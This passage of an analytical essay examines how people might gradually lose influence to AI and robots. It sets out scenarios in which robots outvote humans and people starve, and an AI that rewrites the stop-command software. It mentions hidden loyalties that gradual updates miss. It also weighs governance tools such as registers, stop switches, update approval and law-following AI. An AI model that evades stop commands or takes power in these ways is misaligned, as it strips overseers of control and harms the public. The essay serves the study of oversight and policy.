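The most extreme account is a story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). Omnicide here means the killing of all or almost all people, and in this story nobody sets out to do it. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and make friends with their owners. Some countries grant them legal rights, and AI politicians win office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the world's main producers and consumers. By then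 people are also a minority of voters. Solar panels for the machines earn more than crops, so farmland disappears and most people starve. Machines kill those who protest violently.

In this account, unlike the other two, the robots own property and vote. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose influence even if machines had no rights.

The dates are far too early. In the story, robots soon make up about 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. That would be about 200,000 robots in a city of ten million people, nearly 30 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers sold worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025. The economic argument also needs another step. If farmland became scarce, food prices would rise and farming would pay better, as long as people had money to buy food. For people to starve, they must already have lost their income and any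 government willing to protect them, and the story describes how that happens less clearly than it describes the outcome.

### Who decides where a power plant goes

Suppose a country with as many robots as people needs another power plant. Officials hold the same posts as today, and AI systems do most of the work.

| Step | What the machines do | What people may formally do | What would change the outcome |
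|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Forecast a shortage and request a plant | Set the planning rules | Different rules, made before the forecast |
| Modelling | Compare 4,000 sites and shortlist three | Ask for other sites | Enough knowledge to ask for the right one |
| Approval | Summarise objections and draft the decision | Sign or refuse | A refusal, if the minister can accept the delay |
| Construction | Clear the site and build | Halt the work through a court | An early order that the robots obey |
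| Inspection | Test the plant and write the report | Certify or reject it | An independent test of something the report left out |

The energy minister makes the final choice, but only among the three sites left after software has rejected 3,997. In *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman describes how such a choice might feel. The AI staff work through the night and present a list of options with a recommendation, and their past advice has been excellent. A leader who ignores the recommendation and turns out to be wrong will have a lot to explain, while one who follows it can blame the advice.

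Time also limits her choice. If the forecast shows a shortage in 18 months and a public inquiry takes two years, she still has the right to hold the inquiry, but holding it means accepting six months without enough electricity.

People could have much more effect at the start, when the planning rules are set. Suppose the cheapest site is a valley with 200 homes, and an old industrial site would cost $150 million more. If the rules value each lost home at its market price of $300,000, the homes count for $60 million and the software recommends the valley. If parliament has decided, without knowing about this valley, that forcing a family to leave counts as a loss of $1 million, the homes count for $200 million and the software recommends the industrial site.

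The minister has formal authority if the law gives her the decision, and real influence if wanting something different would change the result. Her record of approvals cannot show whether she has real influence. A minister who accepts all of a hundred recommendations may be a rubber stamp, or she may have staff who know exactly what she wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, likewise does not treat deferring to an AI as a problem in itself or as a sign of disempowerment.

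A better test is whether the planning system's shortlist changes when voters want something different. If they elect a government that promised to protect farmland, the shortlist should change. If the valley still comes first, the other sites may be much worse, or the new instruction may have had no effect. A second model from another developer could help the minister find out which.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe an outcome in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence. They represent human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and count people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain it. By that standard, people in a country whose parliament can still rewrite the planning rules are not permanently disempowered, even if its ministers sign whatever they receive. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that a single number does not show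 who has the influence. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone has some say or that a few families decide most things.

### Pensioners, children and oil states

The argument works only if political influence depends at least partly on economic usefulness. Pensioners are some evidence against this, since most do no paid work, yet governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. Many own homes and savings, and they vote in large numbers. In the 2020 US presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. But pensioners live among workers who love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Their example is therefore good evidence that a group can stop working and keep its influence while others work, but weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works.

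Children have neither jobs nor votes, and rich countries began to treat them better as their labour became less useful. They do well mainly because adults who care about them have power. But children don't choose their guardians and can't dismiss them. Adults looked after by machines might likewise be healthy and rich but unable to remove whoever was in charge.

Oil states are a closer comparison. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as countries that earn most of their money from natural resources instead of their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses such states to argue that governments should pass AI taxes soon, before they lose their reason to care what citizens need.

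Norway doesn't fit this comparison well. It had a parliament and votes for both women and men more than fifty years before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still taxes ordinary workers heavily. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when companies found oil there. In both countries oil money supported the existing form of government, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal.

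Political scientists disagree about whether dependence on natural resources makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Even if oil does weaken democracy, the finding would not transfer directly to AI, because oil states still need people to run schools, ministries and armies.

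The Gulf states also show that people can be useful without having much influence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but they cannot vote and have very little say in government. If they strike, the state can deport them and employers can hire others. Usefulness gives people influence when they can withhold their work and rulers cannot easily replace them. Influence also has other sources, so the premise holds only in a weaker form, that institutions serve people partly because they need them.

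### Living on ownership and votes

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People would stop earning wages, but some people would still own the robots and companies. If AI systems own nothing, all the income from their work goes to human owners, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the earnings at more than 50 per cent.

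An example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital and AI systems own the other 1 per cent, and that all capital earns 20 per cent a year. People spend a quarter of their returns, so their capital grows by 15 per cent a year. The AI systems spend nothing, so their capital grows by the full 20 per cent, and they would own half of all capital after about 108 years. If a government took half of the AI systems' returns in tax, their capital would grow by only 10 per cent a year and their share would shrink from the start.

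Kulveit replied to Davidson that the state has to enforce both property rights and taxes, so more depends on it when wages disappear. Davidson objected that everyone's income already depends on the state. Another reply pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That seems right, and a single bad government could do much more lasting damage to people who have no other way to support themselves.

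Kulveit also doubts that owning something in name means controlling it. Britain's tax office still bears the king's name, but unlike his distant predecessors, he has no real say in what it collects or how the money is spent. A reader objected that the comparison supports the traditional story of takeover by force, because Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. The comparison partly supports both that story and one of gradual loss. Violence broke the monarchy's power, but later monarchs gave up most of what remained without a fight, and none has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708.

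Ownership would in any case protect only the owners. A person with no shares or land gains nothing from a robot company's profits unless a government redistributes them through taxes or the owners choose to share them. Davidson accepts that economic power could become very concentrated, but he distinguishes this from all of humanity losing control, because some people would still be in charge.

Votes are more evenly spread than wealth, and people don't have to work to keep them. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, described to 80,000 Hours how politics might change if most people lived on a basic income from the state. They could become richer only by persuading the government to give their group more, so many would feel forced to become full-time activists. Others might argue that the resources needed to support one "legacy human" could run many virtual beings who seemed more deserving.

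The number of robots would matter most directly in voting. In a world with as many robots as people, giving each robot a vote would leave human voters in the minority, because children cannot vote. If one company's model ran all the robots, that company might decide every election. This is a good reason not to give machines the vote, whatever other rights they may deserve.

### Whether honest advisers would restore influence

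A farmer in the valley cannot read a ten-thousand-page planning model, but her own AI adviser could. By morning it might find that the model had underestimated the flood risk and file an objection. Davidson suggests that AI systems representing each person's political interests could solve many oversight problems. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

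Advisers would help the farmer more where she lacks knowledge than where she lacks leverage. An honest adviser can tell her that the ministry has ignored her, but it cannot make the ministry listen. If a million citizens each send a well-argued objection, the ministry will need AI to weigh them, and the outcome will depend on the instructions given to that AI.

Kulveit worries mainly about whom the state's AI would serve. If it serves the government as an institution, ministers may end up approving decisions that no human shaped. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case would not notice that this was happening and change the AI's goals. He also pointed out that a state's formal goals usually include protecting its people, so an AI that pursued those goals would not abandon the public.

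Davidson's strongest objection is that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have every reason to cooperate to keep control if truthful advisers warned them that they were about to lose it. He guesses that humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose power in this way than through misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power in human hands.

There are several proposed explanations of how leaders could lose control. Kulveit thinks the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. Another author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI does as it pleases afterwards. Leaders might also fail to cooperate because they can't agree on how to divide the benefits. These explanations show that leaders could lose control, but not that they probably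 would. The dispute matters less for everybody else, because citizens who can no longer remove their leaders have lost that power whether or not the leaders still command the machines.

The two sides also disagree about alignment. Kulveit holds that the argument works even if AI does what its developers want and resolves conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. Davidson would worry far less in that case. He finds the argument most distinctive when AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power, and he doubts AI would stay that way. He argues that millions of fast AI researchers would either help correct the remaining faults or be too misaligned to help.

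Davidson nevertheless builds a version of the argument that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other companies adapt the leaders' models for customers. Honest AI is available, but most people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Those who insist on honest AI grow less influential, partly because they start fewer AI companies.

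*Who's in Charge?* suggests how such a drift might begin. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will compete with people who use AI assistants. If workers with assistants are more efficient, they will win the work even when the results reflect human values less well. For example, a planner who accepts an AI model's estimate of what a village is worth can finish in a day, while one who interviews the villagers needs a month.

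### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis leaves out resistance, since its feedback loops only make matters worse. He thinks people would react to losing their jobs and influence, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He expects supporters and opponents of AI to form rival political blocs, and notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organising.

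This is a fair criticism of any account in which the public only watches. But resistance matters only if it succeeds. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and sent troops against the textile workers, and the machines stayed. Jedlička also cites the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which was partly over AI. The writers won limits on its use, largely because the studios could not make new programmes without them. Their success is evidence that resistance works while employers still need the people who resist, which fits the argument he is criticising.

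His other main objection is that countries differ. The thesis predicts a permanent loss of influence across the world, but the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in very different ways. A country that protected human jobs could keep the skills that others lost. It might also show voters elsewhere that another arrangement was possible. Military competition would put pressure on such a country, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but a small country with strong allies might resist that pressure for a long time.

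Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. That is a good reason to expect some correction, but a weaker one if each year of delay also weakens the institutions that would have to respond. In the valley, residents could fight the first power plant through courts and newspapers staffed by people. By the twentieth plant, those courts and newspapers might rely on the same AI systems as the ministry.

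### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject an earlier step in this argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously while people remained in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, and they think its largest economic effects will take decades.

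They distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and the much slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. A model can pass a bar examination without being able to do a lawyer's job. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases in an independent test at a hospital. Companies developing self-driving cars had to gather experience on real roads and could not learn faster by allowing more crashes.

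Organisations also have to change before they benefit much from a new technology. American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor achieved little. Owners gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, which meant new buildings and different jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that more capable AI must escape human control. They distinguish an AI system's abilities from the power people give it. Engineers can audit systems, limit what they have access to, and install automatic cut-offs without having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their work telling AI what to do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. They think badly controlled AI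 will usually be bad business, and that regulation can help make it so. The driverless-car company Cruise, for example, lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later gave up on robotaxis.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that people will still be needed. They also dispute the claim that people can't inspect enough of what machines do to stay in control. But their argument does not refute the claim that institutions would neglect people if people were no longer needed. They themselves count concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy among the serious risks of AI.

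Robotaxis support the argument that AI will spread slowly, since Waymo had reached only 15 American cities 17 years after Google began the project. Software can spread faster, though, because it needs no factories. The argument that careless companies will fail is also weaker when other people bear the damage, because checking an AI system's work may then cost a company more than it saves.

People can come to depend on a technology even if they adopt it slowly. Electricity took decades to spread, and no modern city can now do without it. People stayed in charge of it partly because they ran the power stations and served on the commissions that regulated them. Whether people stay in charge of AI in the same way depends on whether they remain better than other AI systems at supervising it. How often plans change after a human supervisor objects would be a better measure of human control than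 the number of supervisors, because a ministry could employ thousands of them just to sign reports.

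## Rules and institutions that might keep such a world governable

People can control machines without supervising each one. For example, no official watches any of the world's 1.7 billion motor vehicles for long.

### How a few officials govern a billion cars

A number plate connects each car to a person. Driving tests keep some incompetent people off the road, and compulsory insurance pays victims and charges careless drivers more. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous defect has to repair every car of that model. Traffic law lets two drivers who have never met get through a junction without negotiating.

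These rules seem to work. In the United States, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, compared with about 1.3 in 2023, although better roads and hospitals account for some of the drop. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people a year still die on the roads worldwide, so people can govern a dangerous machine without making it safe.

Governments control people in much the same way. England and Wales have roughly one police officer for every 400 people. In the earlier example, 50 million people supervise ten billion machines, which is one supervisor for every 200 machines, or twice the ratio of police to people. A police force can be this small because most people obey most laws even when nobody is watching.

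Machines could be easier to govern than people. Engineers can limit a robot's speed in software and send the same correction to every robot of that model, whereas a fined driver may speed again. A robot can keep a full record of what it did. Inspectors can run its software through a million simulated emergencies before it enters a house, which they cannot do with a human driver. Governments would deal with perhaps a few dozen manufacturers instead of a billion drivers, and they could start regulating early. Congress passed the first general federal law on car safety in 1966, when Americans already had about 90 million vehicles. Manufacturers have so far built only a tiny fraction of ten billion humanoids.

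This argument is persuasive for machines that each do one job for one owner, but weaker for general-purpose robots because, unlike cars, they can plan. An AI system with a delivery target may find ways of meeting it that no inspector foresaw. Robots might also be easier to coordinate. Drivers could paralyse a country by parking across its main roads at noon, but millions of them would have to agree to do it, whereas robots that run one model might need only one instruction. Inspecting a robot is also less informative than inspecting a car. Brakes wear out slowly, so a car that passes is probably still safe three months later, but a robot may receive new software the day after it passes and behave differently. Many modern cars download updates too, so they already have this problem to some extent.

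A few officials can govern a large population only if many subordinates cooperate. In the 1930s, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service were able to administer a country of more than 300 million people because hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, police officers and soldiers carried out their instructions. British rule ended partly because that cooperation weakened. In an AI-saturated economy, machines would do those jobs. A small government could rule ten billion robots if nearly all of them reliably followed the rules. Without that compliance, number plates and fines would achieve little.

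### Registration

Of the four tests of governability, registration mainly serves the first, because it helps people find out what the machines do.

China has gone furthest. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), a national platform gives each humanoid a 29-digit code identifying its country, manufacturer, model and serial number. Companies may not sell or deploy an unregistered humanoid in China. They must recall robots with common defects and may not refurbish scrapped ones for resale. By late May 2026, more than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 robots.

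Registering robots takes little effort, especially at the start. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that an official expected over 100,000 for the year. These figures probably include models that the International Federation of Robotics leaves out of its much lower count. If the figures are roughly right, a register that began in 2026 could include most of the humanoids ever made.

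The Chinese code identifies a robot and its manufacturer, but not who can change the robot's goals. If one company builds a million robots and another supplies their software, inspectors need to know about both. A more useful register would record who can send each robot updates and orders, and which model it runs. American rules meet part of this need by requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the position of the operator or the take-off point.

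People can evade a register by copying a code or building robots in secret, and software agents have no body to carry a number plate. The larger problem may be privacy. A list of household robots is also a list of cameras and microphones in people's homes, and a government planning a crackdown would find that list very useful.

### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for harm has a reason to correct its machines before anyone orders it to. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of a self-driving car compensate the victim first, then lets it recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove what was wrong with the software. A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as defective goods if they put the product on the market after 9 December 2026.

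Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers a million robots, and each has one chance in a thousand of doing $100,000 of damage in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays about a thousand claims a year, or $100 million, and can charge a little over $100 per robot. If the only danger is instead a shared fault that has one chance in a thousand each year of making every robot do that damage at once, the average cost is the same, but in the year it happens the insurer owes $100 billion, about a thousand years of premiums.

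American law handles a similar problem with nuclear power by making the owners of all large reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. This gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. Robot companies could share losses in the same way, but the nuclear scheme also caps the owners' total liability, leaving the public with any losses above the cap. Liability also assumes that a court can make the company pay. It offers little protection against a company whose machines the police cannot overpower, or against losses that have no market price, such as a stolen election.

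### Spreading control over many operators

Governments could limit how much essential robot work any one operator or model does, whereas competition law usually looks at a company's share of a market. If a single model runs all of a city's water pumps, people can stop it only by giving up running water. If five models each run a fifth of the pumps, the city can switch off a faulty one and ration water for a few days. Dividing the work makes it less disruptive to correct a model and easier to remove a commander, because the other operators can keep working in the meantime.

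The drawback of these limits is that five models need five sets of tests and spare parts, and the best model would do only a fifth of the work. The limits would also fail if the five companies used the same chips, cloud provider or underlying AI model.

Even separate development may give less protection than it seems. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program. They ran a million test cases and found that different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI developers who train similar systems on similar data may well produce models that are more alike than the students' programs were, so regulators would have to test whether models fail together rather than just count brands.

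### Stopping safely and approving updates

Almost everyone agrees that people should be able to stop a robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to remotely stop an autonomous mobile machine, start it or move it to safety, and the machine must not operate when this function is inactive.

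The last rule makes sense for one forklift. If a million robots followed it, a failure of the supervisors' network would stop them all at once, and the robotaxis in San Francisco showed how much trouble even a partial stoppage can cause. A large population of robots needs different defaults for different work. A robot carrying a patient could put the patient down and wait, while a water pump could keep running at its last safe setting. Engineers would have to make each response work without a network, and operators would have to practise them. This work would account for most of the cost.

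A stop command fails if the AI system can rewrite the software that receives it, so the last resort has to be physical. The Machinery Regulation requires mobile machines to have an accessible device for disconnecting the battery. With as many robots as people, each person would have only one robot to disconnect, but this would work only if the robots let people get close enough.

Requiring approval for software updates is a way to prevent trouble rather than stop it after it starts. A named person, or a public authority for the largest fleets, would have to approve each new version before it spread. This would help people correct faults early and give them a say over the robots' aims, which an update can change.

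On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for 78 minutes, and Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers. A gradual release, which sends an update to a few computers first, would probably have caught the fault, because the computers failed almost at once. In a large fleet, a gradual release can reveal even rare faults. If a company sends an update to a thousandth of ten billion robots, ten million robots receive it. A fault that strikes one robot in a million each day would appear about ten times on the first day.

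Carmakers already follow some rules of this kind. A United Nations regulation that the EU applies requires them to record their updates and involve the approval authority when an update affects something it approved. Since 2025, China has required carmakers to register updates with regulators before sending them.

Releasing updates gradually would not reveal a hidden loyalty that stays inactive until something triggers it, and the official who approves an update may have read only the company's own summary. Delay is also dangerous, because hackers can attack the old software while a fix awaits approval. Regulators would need an emergency procedure, and companies would soon be tempted to call ordinary updates emergencies.

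### AI that obeys the law

All of these rules depend on someone outside the machine noticing a problem. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. The proposal is meant for agents that can do computer work as well as human experts and could therefore break the law with the same skill.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal for law-following AI, explains that a law-following agent would refuse to take illegal actions even when they would benefit the people it works for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An accountant who commits fraud on her employer's instructions is still guilty of fraud, so she has a reason to refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* quotes O'Keefe and colleagues' argument that agency law developed on the assumption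 that agents have their own duty to obey the law. An employer who could replace the accountant with software that had no such duty could commit fraud much more easily.

Unlike most of these proposals, law-following AI takes hardly more work with many machines than with a few, because every copy carries the same constraint. A legislature could change the machines' aims by changing the law. It might also be easier to remove a bad commander, because his orders would lose their authority when he lost his office. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to give agents public power only after verifying that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

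Armed machines raise the most serious difficulties for this idea, but it has problems in civilian life too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that actions that are harmless when people do them may be harmful when AI systems do them faster or on a larger scale. For example, anyone may buy ten bags of rice. If ten million household robots each buy ten bags within a minute of receiving the same storm warning, the shops will be empty although no robot has broken the law. Legislatures would need new rules for what machines do collectively. Many offences also depend on intent, and it is unclear what would count as intent in an AI system.

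Developers would also have to make AI systems meet their obligation to follow the law. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making AI systems reliably value what people care about. The same doubt applies to making them value the law. But the law may be an easier target than human values in general, because legislatures have written much of it down and testers can compare a model's choices with court decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article only a first step, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still cautiously describe law-following AI as "plausibly desirable".

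### Limits on factories, chips and power

People lose much of their leverage once machines can reproduce without them, so a government might try to prevent that. Around 2000 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, proposed guidelines under which artificial replicators would be unable to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. For robots, a government could reserve one essential part, such as a motor controller, for factories that people run. The robots could do all the other work, but their numbers would shrink if people stopped supplying the part.

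A quota on robots built without human labour would be another way to do this. In Zaccone and colleagues' model, the quota would have to keep the production–feedback number below 1. If robots last ten years and their productivity stays constant, a population of 100 million could build just under 10 million new robots a year without human labour and still not sustain itself. The quota would not limit how many more robots people could build.

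These limits would help people to correct the machines, because a strike would still matter. But they would be very expensive, because they slow growth by design, and a country that accepted them could fall behind one that did not. The rules would also be hard to write, since a machine that cuts gears for dishwashers can usually cut gears for robots.

Keep The Future Human doubts that regulation would help with several of the risks of AGI, and asks whether it would stop companies from replacing workers wholesale or letting AI run the business. Legislatures have the power to pass such laws, so the doubt is about whether they would use it. Voters would have to give up wealth to avoid a danger that many of them could not see, while their country's rivals kept growing.

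Controls on chips would reach the whole industry through a few suppliers. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could license the sale of chips for robots, or require chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their permission. These controls would not affect existing robots unless their chips already needed such permission, and would fail if robots could do their work with ordinary chips.

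States can restrict the supply of robots when they want to. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that from 29 December exporters will need licences for some legged and wheel-legged robots, components and software. But China's purpose is to control who abroad gets machines with military uses, which is much easier to support politically than a limit on robots at home.

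Cutting off the robots' electricity would be a more precise control. Most humanoids today run for only a few hours on a charge. If cities put robot chargers on their own circuits, they could stop most humanoids within a day without cutting power to hospitals. Separate circuits would cost little while there are few robots. They would stop working as a control if the robots ran the grid or had their own power stations.

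### Rules that work against each other

A switch that could stop every robot in a country would make correction much easier, but whoever held it could threaten the country with hunger. One answer is to divide control of the switch. Suppose five people hold keys and any three can stop the robots. If each independently has a one in ten chance of being willing to misuse a key, the chance that at least three are willing is just under 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single holder. The arrangement also helps in a real emergency. If each keyholder is out of reach a tenth of the time, the chance that fewer than three can respond is again just under 1 per cent.

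Those figures mean very little if the president appoints all five keyholders. Separate switches for each region would limit the damage from misuse, but people would need longer to stop a fault that had spread everywhere.

Spreading control across fifty models instead of one makes a shared fault less likely, but the regulator then needs many more experts and must persuade fifty companies to act. Regulators could ease this tradeoff by specifying what robots must do but not how. For example, they could require every robot to lower a patient safely within ten seconds of a failure, while letting each company use its own software. Chip licensing makes the tradeoff worse, because it gives one authority power over all the companies whose independence was supposed to provide protection.

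How strict the rules are should therefore probably depend on what machines can do together. A dishwashing arm needs a registration number and an insurance policy, but a model that handles a tenth of a country's food deliveries needs gradual updates, practised fallbacks and a divided stop switch, even if the company that controls it owns no robots.

### The law at the end of 2026

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Under the text as it stood in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 14*), high-risk AI systems must let people monitor them, override their output and halt them safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

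The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including safety systems for electricity and water supplies, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

Under the same regulation, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Robots that count as machinery should therefore be subject to similar requirements, but these have not been written yet.

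The grace period matters more for machines that companies can copy by the million. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling any number of identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Frequent updates would probably end many exemptions, but companies might delay improvements to keep theirs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

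The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (Murphy 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). Besides the stopping rules, it requires machines to identify their safety software and to keep a log of new versions for five years. According to the European Parliament's summary, six higher-risk categories, including safety components that change their behaviour through machine learning, also need an assessment by an outside body. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the software and logging duties, citing unclear standards and high costs. Manufacturers have an interest in delay, but the EU also gave the lack of standards as the reason for postponing its own AI rules.

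China has more rules for humanoids, though many are still drafts. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan for standards on testing, safety and identification by 2028. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under guidelines dated 30 November, developers should let people take control of robots and pause or shut them down. In December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard with tamper-proof identifiers, which suggests that the existing codes may not yet have the full force of one.

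American rules are more scattered. Humanoid robots fall mostly under general laws on workplace and product safety. Road safety law allows software recalls, and in November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. The California law that gives emergency workers a fast way to reach robotaxi companies also lets officials order a fleet out of an area. The company must send the order to its cars within two minutes.

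| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | One AI system and the people overseeing it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | One machine, or machines designed to work together |
| Chinese humanoid codes | In use | Every humanoid sold or deployed in China |
| Chinese ethics standard | Proposed | The design and use of each humanoid |
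| California emergency orders | In force since July 2026 | One company's robotaxis in one area |
| Chinese export licences | Start on 29 December 2026 | Certain robots and parts leaving China |

Most of these rules apply to one product at a time. Article 14 does not limit how many systems one person may oversee, so a company could fit a thousand robots with stop buttons and employ one person to oversee them all. The Chinese register covers a whole population of robots, and the California law treats a fleet as a unit, but neither shows what share of a country's food supply depends on one model, or how many robots one company could command in an emergency. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that global data on human override and the completeness of audit logs do not yet exist.

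Banking law might be a model for regulating a whole population of machines. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to list the banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. These banks must hold extra capital and help prepare plans for winding them up without a wider collapse. A similar law could identify any robot operator a city cannot do without and require it to show that another operator could take over within days. A court could then remove the company's directors without stopping the water supply. Such plans can still fail in a crisis. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank neared collapse in March 2023, the government arranged its sale to UBS instead.
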